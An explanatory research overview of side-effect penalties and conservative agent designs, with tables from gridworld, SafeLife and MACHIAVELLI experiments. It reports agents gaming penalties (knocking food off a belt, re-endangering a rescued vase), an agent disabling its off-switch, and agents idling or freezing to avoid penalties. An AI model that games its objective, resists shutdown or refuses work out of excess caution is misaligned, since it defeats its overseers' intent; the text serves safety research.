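Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as the baseline for an impact penalty in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised for a change it didn't cause. The agent learned to avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*.

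The inaction baseline fixes the sushi problem but leads to *offsetting*. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. If the agent loses 1 point per step for this deviation and 18 steps remain, putting the vase back on the belt saves almost 18 points. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

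The table gives results for relative reachability with discounting. In the box test, the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner if it can't get the box back out.

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | mostly | yes | no |
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

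The unpenalised agent had little trouble with the sushi or the vase, so the penalty itself caused both kinds of misbehaviour.

Stepwise inaction did best because it penalizes each effect once, when the agent causes it, but it handles delayed effects poorly. In one of the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent's operators will switch it off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it has a value of 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being switched off is far larger. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the results fixes this. With this addition, AUP got the best outcome in all five gridworlds,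 including the one with the off-switch, where the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and never reach the goal. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed two of the five.

These results show what a penalty can do with a well-chosen weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on the designer's true objective, which included the side effects. A designer who could measure all the side effects, as this method requires, wouldn't need a general impact penalty. The experiments therefore don't show how often a weight chosen in practice would produce an idle agent.

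### Larger tests in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. Changing green patterns doesn't affect its reward, and in some levels yellow patterns grow at random. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, excluding the goals and the agent's own cell.

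In the table, task performance is a share of the maximum, except in the last task, where it is the share of levels completed. An agent that touches nothing has a green score of 0 and a yellow score of about 0.1, because the yellow patterns change anyway.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
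| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | – |
| Building, with random growth | 0 | 48% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removing, with random growth | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Walking to an exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 | – |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 | – |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 | – |

In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns about tenfold. The agent destroyed new growth because it counts as a departure from the starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. With a weight of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing. The green scores fell from 0.28 to 0.01, which would look like steady progress towards safety to someone who saw only those scores.

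With the penalty, the walking agents rarely reached the exit, but they did no less damage. They still moved around and disturbed patterns, so a fall in task performance doesn't always mean an agent is idle.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in the same game with a single auxiliary goal, which a small network produced from random exploration. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The table compares this agent with one that had no penalty.

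| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | higher | 28% as many |
| Removing, easy levels | about the same | about 75% |
| Building, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Building, with random growth | 111% as much | 39% |

It is surprising that the penalty raised the task reward, since it can't improve the best possible policy for the task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a second set of runs on the easy building levels with the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent, and results varied with the levels the program happened to generate.

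They also tried final weights of 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and as the weight rose further it stopped moving entirely. They explain that when the penalty grows too fast, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. That would be a failure of training, like the idle agents in the Doom tests, but doing nothing could also be the best policy at those weights. Scoring the working agent from the 0.1 run with a weight of 5 would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report that.

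### Sampling ordinary actions and planning for the worst

Impact measures change what the agent scores but still have it search for the highest score. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which changes the search instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market and whose objective omits the harm of a market crash. A maximiser would crash the market if that made the most money.

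A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as trades that human traders make. It ranks them by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. If q is 0.1, each remaining trade becomes ten times as likely. So if one ordinary trade in 10,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer makes a disastrous trade at most once in 1,000. In general, it multiplies the risk by at most 1/q. Lowering q improves the expected profit but weakens the guarantee, which becomes worthless in this example at q = 0.0001. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering q seems to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. It also asks where a trustworthy collection of actions would come from.

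*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps many models of the world, each with a probability. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, then chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best.

Suppose a delivery robot has three models, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Crossing an icy bridge has a value of 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, where the bridge collapses. The long road has a value of at least 0.4 in all three. With β at 0.8, the robot considers only the first two models and crosses the bridge. With β at 0.95, it considers all three and takes the road.

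The robot can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human operator. It does so if its best worst case is 0, or if its estimate of what the mentor would achieve exceeds its own worst case by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event, though the mentor still might. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the exact method needs far too much computation to run.

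The three designs behave differently when every option looks dangerous. An agent with a heavily weighted impact penalty does nothing, whether or not that is safe. A quantilizer has no test for safety, so it picks an action as usual. If waiting makes up 5 per cent of ordinary actions and ranks in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 waits half the time. The pessimistic agent asks a mentor for help. It judges inaction by its worst case, like any other option, so it accounts for the possibility that doing nothing might be disastrous. Asking for help seems the best of the three responses, but it depends on the mentor being available and knowing what to do.

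### When doing nothing is harmful

The no-op is a poor reference point for an agent driving a car, because doing nothing on a winding road soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a worse possibility, in which the agent decides that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

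The AUP formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the auxiliary values total 2 if the car does nothing and crashes, and 20 if it steers. The penalty for steering is 18 and the scale is 2, so the ratio is 9. At a weight of 0.67, the default in the gridworlds, steering reduces the car's reward by about 6 points. The scale makes the problem worse because it shrinks when inaction is disastrous. Unless the task reward includes a large penalty for crashing, the formula should favor doing nothing.

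Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losing options, so it doesn't penalize steering. But Krakovna and colleagues found that, with an inaction baseline, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch, while an agent penalized for any change didn't. They note that penalizing any change makes it harder for an agent to bring about improvements. A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that may resist shutdown and one that may fail to prevent an accident, or find a better baseline than inaction.

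For a car, a better baseline might be to follow the road, though such a default is hard to define for every task. Overman and Bayati use a default action in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players face moral choices. Players cannot choose to do nothing, so the safe action is the option that breaks the fewest ethical rules. An agent that always took it still earned 35 points in one game, compared with 54 for an agent with no restrictions.

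Harmful caution can also come from how a machine makes predictions. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that move through crowds. A typical planner predicts where each person will go, with more uncertainty the further ahead it predicts. Suppose two people stand in a corridor 3 metres wide, and the robot can predict each one's position two seconds from now only to within 0.8 metres either way. Their possible positions can cover 3.2 metres, so no path looks safe and the robot freezes, even though people often walk through such corridors.

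Trautman and Krause argue that robots get stuck in crowds mainly because their planners don't account for people making room for one another. Such a planner will find no gap in a dense enough crowd, however well it predicts each person separately. Their model predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, so the robot's plan can allow for others stepping aside a little. In a later experiment with 488 runs in dense crowds, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as an extended version of this model.

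Stopping can also cause problems on public roads. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed. Engineers designed this precaution, so it isn't reward hacking, but it shows a weakness in any agent that defers to a mentor, because an unusual event can make every copy of the agent request help at the same time.

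### Telling caution from gaming

An idle agent may be showing the restraint its designer wanted, or it may be exploiting a penalty that is easiest to avoid by not working. Its penalty score is excellent in both cases, so other tests are needed to tell them apart. Most of these tests require few resources.

One way to test a conservative method is to compare its agent with the null policy, which does nothing, on the designer's true objective. The gridworlds of Turner and colleagues give 1 point for the task and subtract 2 for the side effect, so an agent that never moves scores 0. In the crate test, the ordinary agent scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing, and a careful agent scores 1. A conservative method is useful there only if it scores above 0. But in the off-switch test, 0 is the best possible score, and an agent that does nothing has behaved correctly.

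A stricter test compares the penalised agent with an unpenalised agent that is switched off at random. Switching an agent off half the time halves both its damage and its work, so a penalty should reduce damage by more than this for the same amount of work. In the SafeLife building task without random growth, a penalty weight of 1 kept 88 per cent of the work. Running the unpenalised agent 88 per cent of the time would give a damage score of about 0.31. The penalised agent scored 0.21, so it had learned to avoid some damage. With random growth, the same weight kept 60 per cent of the work. Running the unpenalised agent 60 per cent of the time would give a score of 0.16, but the penalised agent scored 0.23, so the penalty did worse than random switching. Wainwright and Eckersley appear to have trained one agent for each setting, so another run might give different results.

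This comparison should report task performance and side effects together for the same agent. A table of side effects alone would rank the null policy first in every SafeLife task. The comparison should also include side effects that the penalty doesn't target, because the removal agents looked safer on green patterns while they were destroying the yellow ones.

Loosening the budget tests whether the limit is holding the agent back. Overman and Bayati's method lets the user set a target rate of violations, then applies the multiplier rule from constrained learning after every step while the agent is in use. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to offset one violation. An idle agent therefore slowly becomes bolder again. The table shows results from *Hero of Kendrickstone*,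 one of the MACHIAVELLI games. The last column shows what choosing at random between the safest agent and the unrestricted agent would earn at the same violation rate.

| Target | Violations | Reward | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| No restriction | 21.5% | 54.0 | 54.0 |

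The reward rises as the target loosens, so the strict limit was holding back useful work. The method does no better than the coin at a 5 per cent target, but clearly better at 15 per cent. In a second game, it beat the coin at all three targets. Each row averages ten runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences may be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both chose the moves and counted the violations, so any harms it fails to detect would be missing from the table.

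A fixed weight can be too strict at one time and too loose at another. Overman and Bayati show this in a gridworld where an agent should avoid harming animals that are common in summer and rare in winter. With the weight λ fixed at 0.2, the agent once stood still for 33 of 70 steps in winter and visited 19 squares. An agent with an adjustable weight visited 36 squares but did almost three times as much harm, 55 units against 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, but others might not, since the second agent also did more harm per square visited.

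If the agent still doesn't do the task after the designer loosens the limit, the limit may not be the cause. The agent may have lost the ability to do the task, or never learned it, and the designer should restart training from a policy that works. If the agent does the task only when the limit allows more than a certain level of harm, it may have no safer way to do the task, and the designer must decide whether the task is worth that harm.

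It also helps to put the agent in a situation where doing nothing causes harm. The vase on the conveyor belt is a small example if the designer removes the reward for rescuing it. An agent that has learned to prevent damage should still save the vase, while one that has learned only to keep its penalty low will let it fall. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline encourages the agent to let the vase fall, so a designer who wants it saved has to include that in the task reward.
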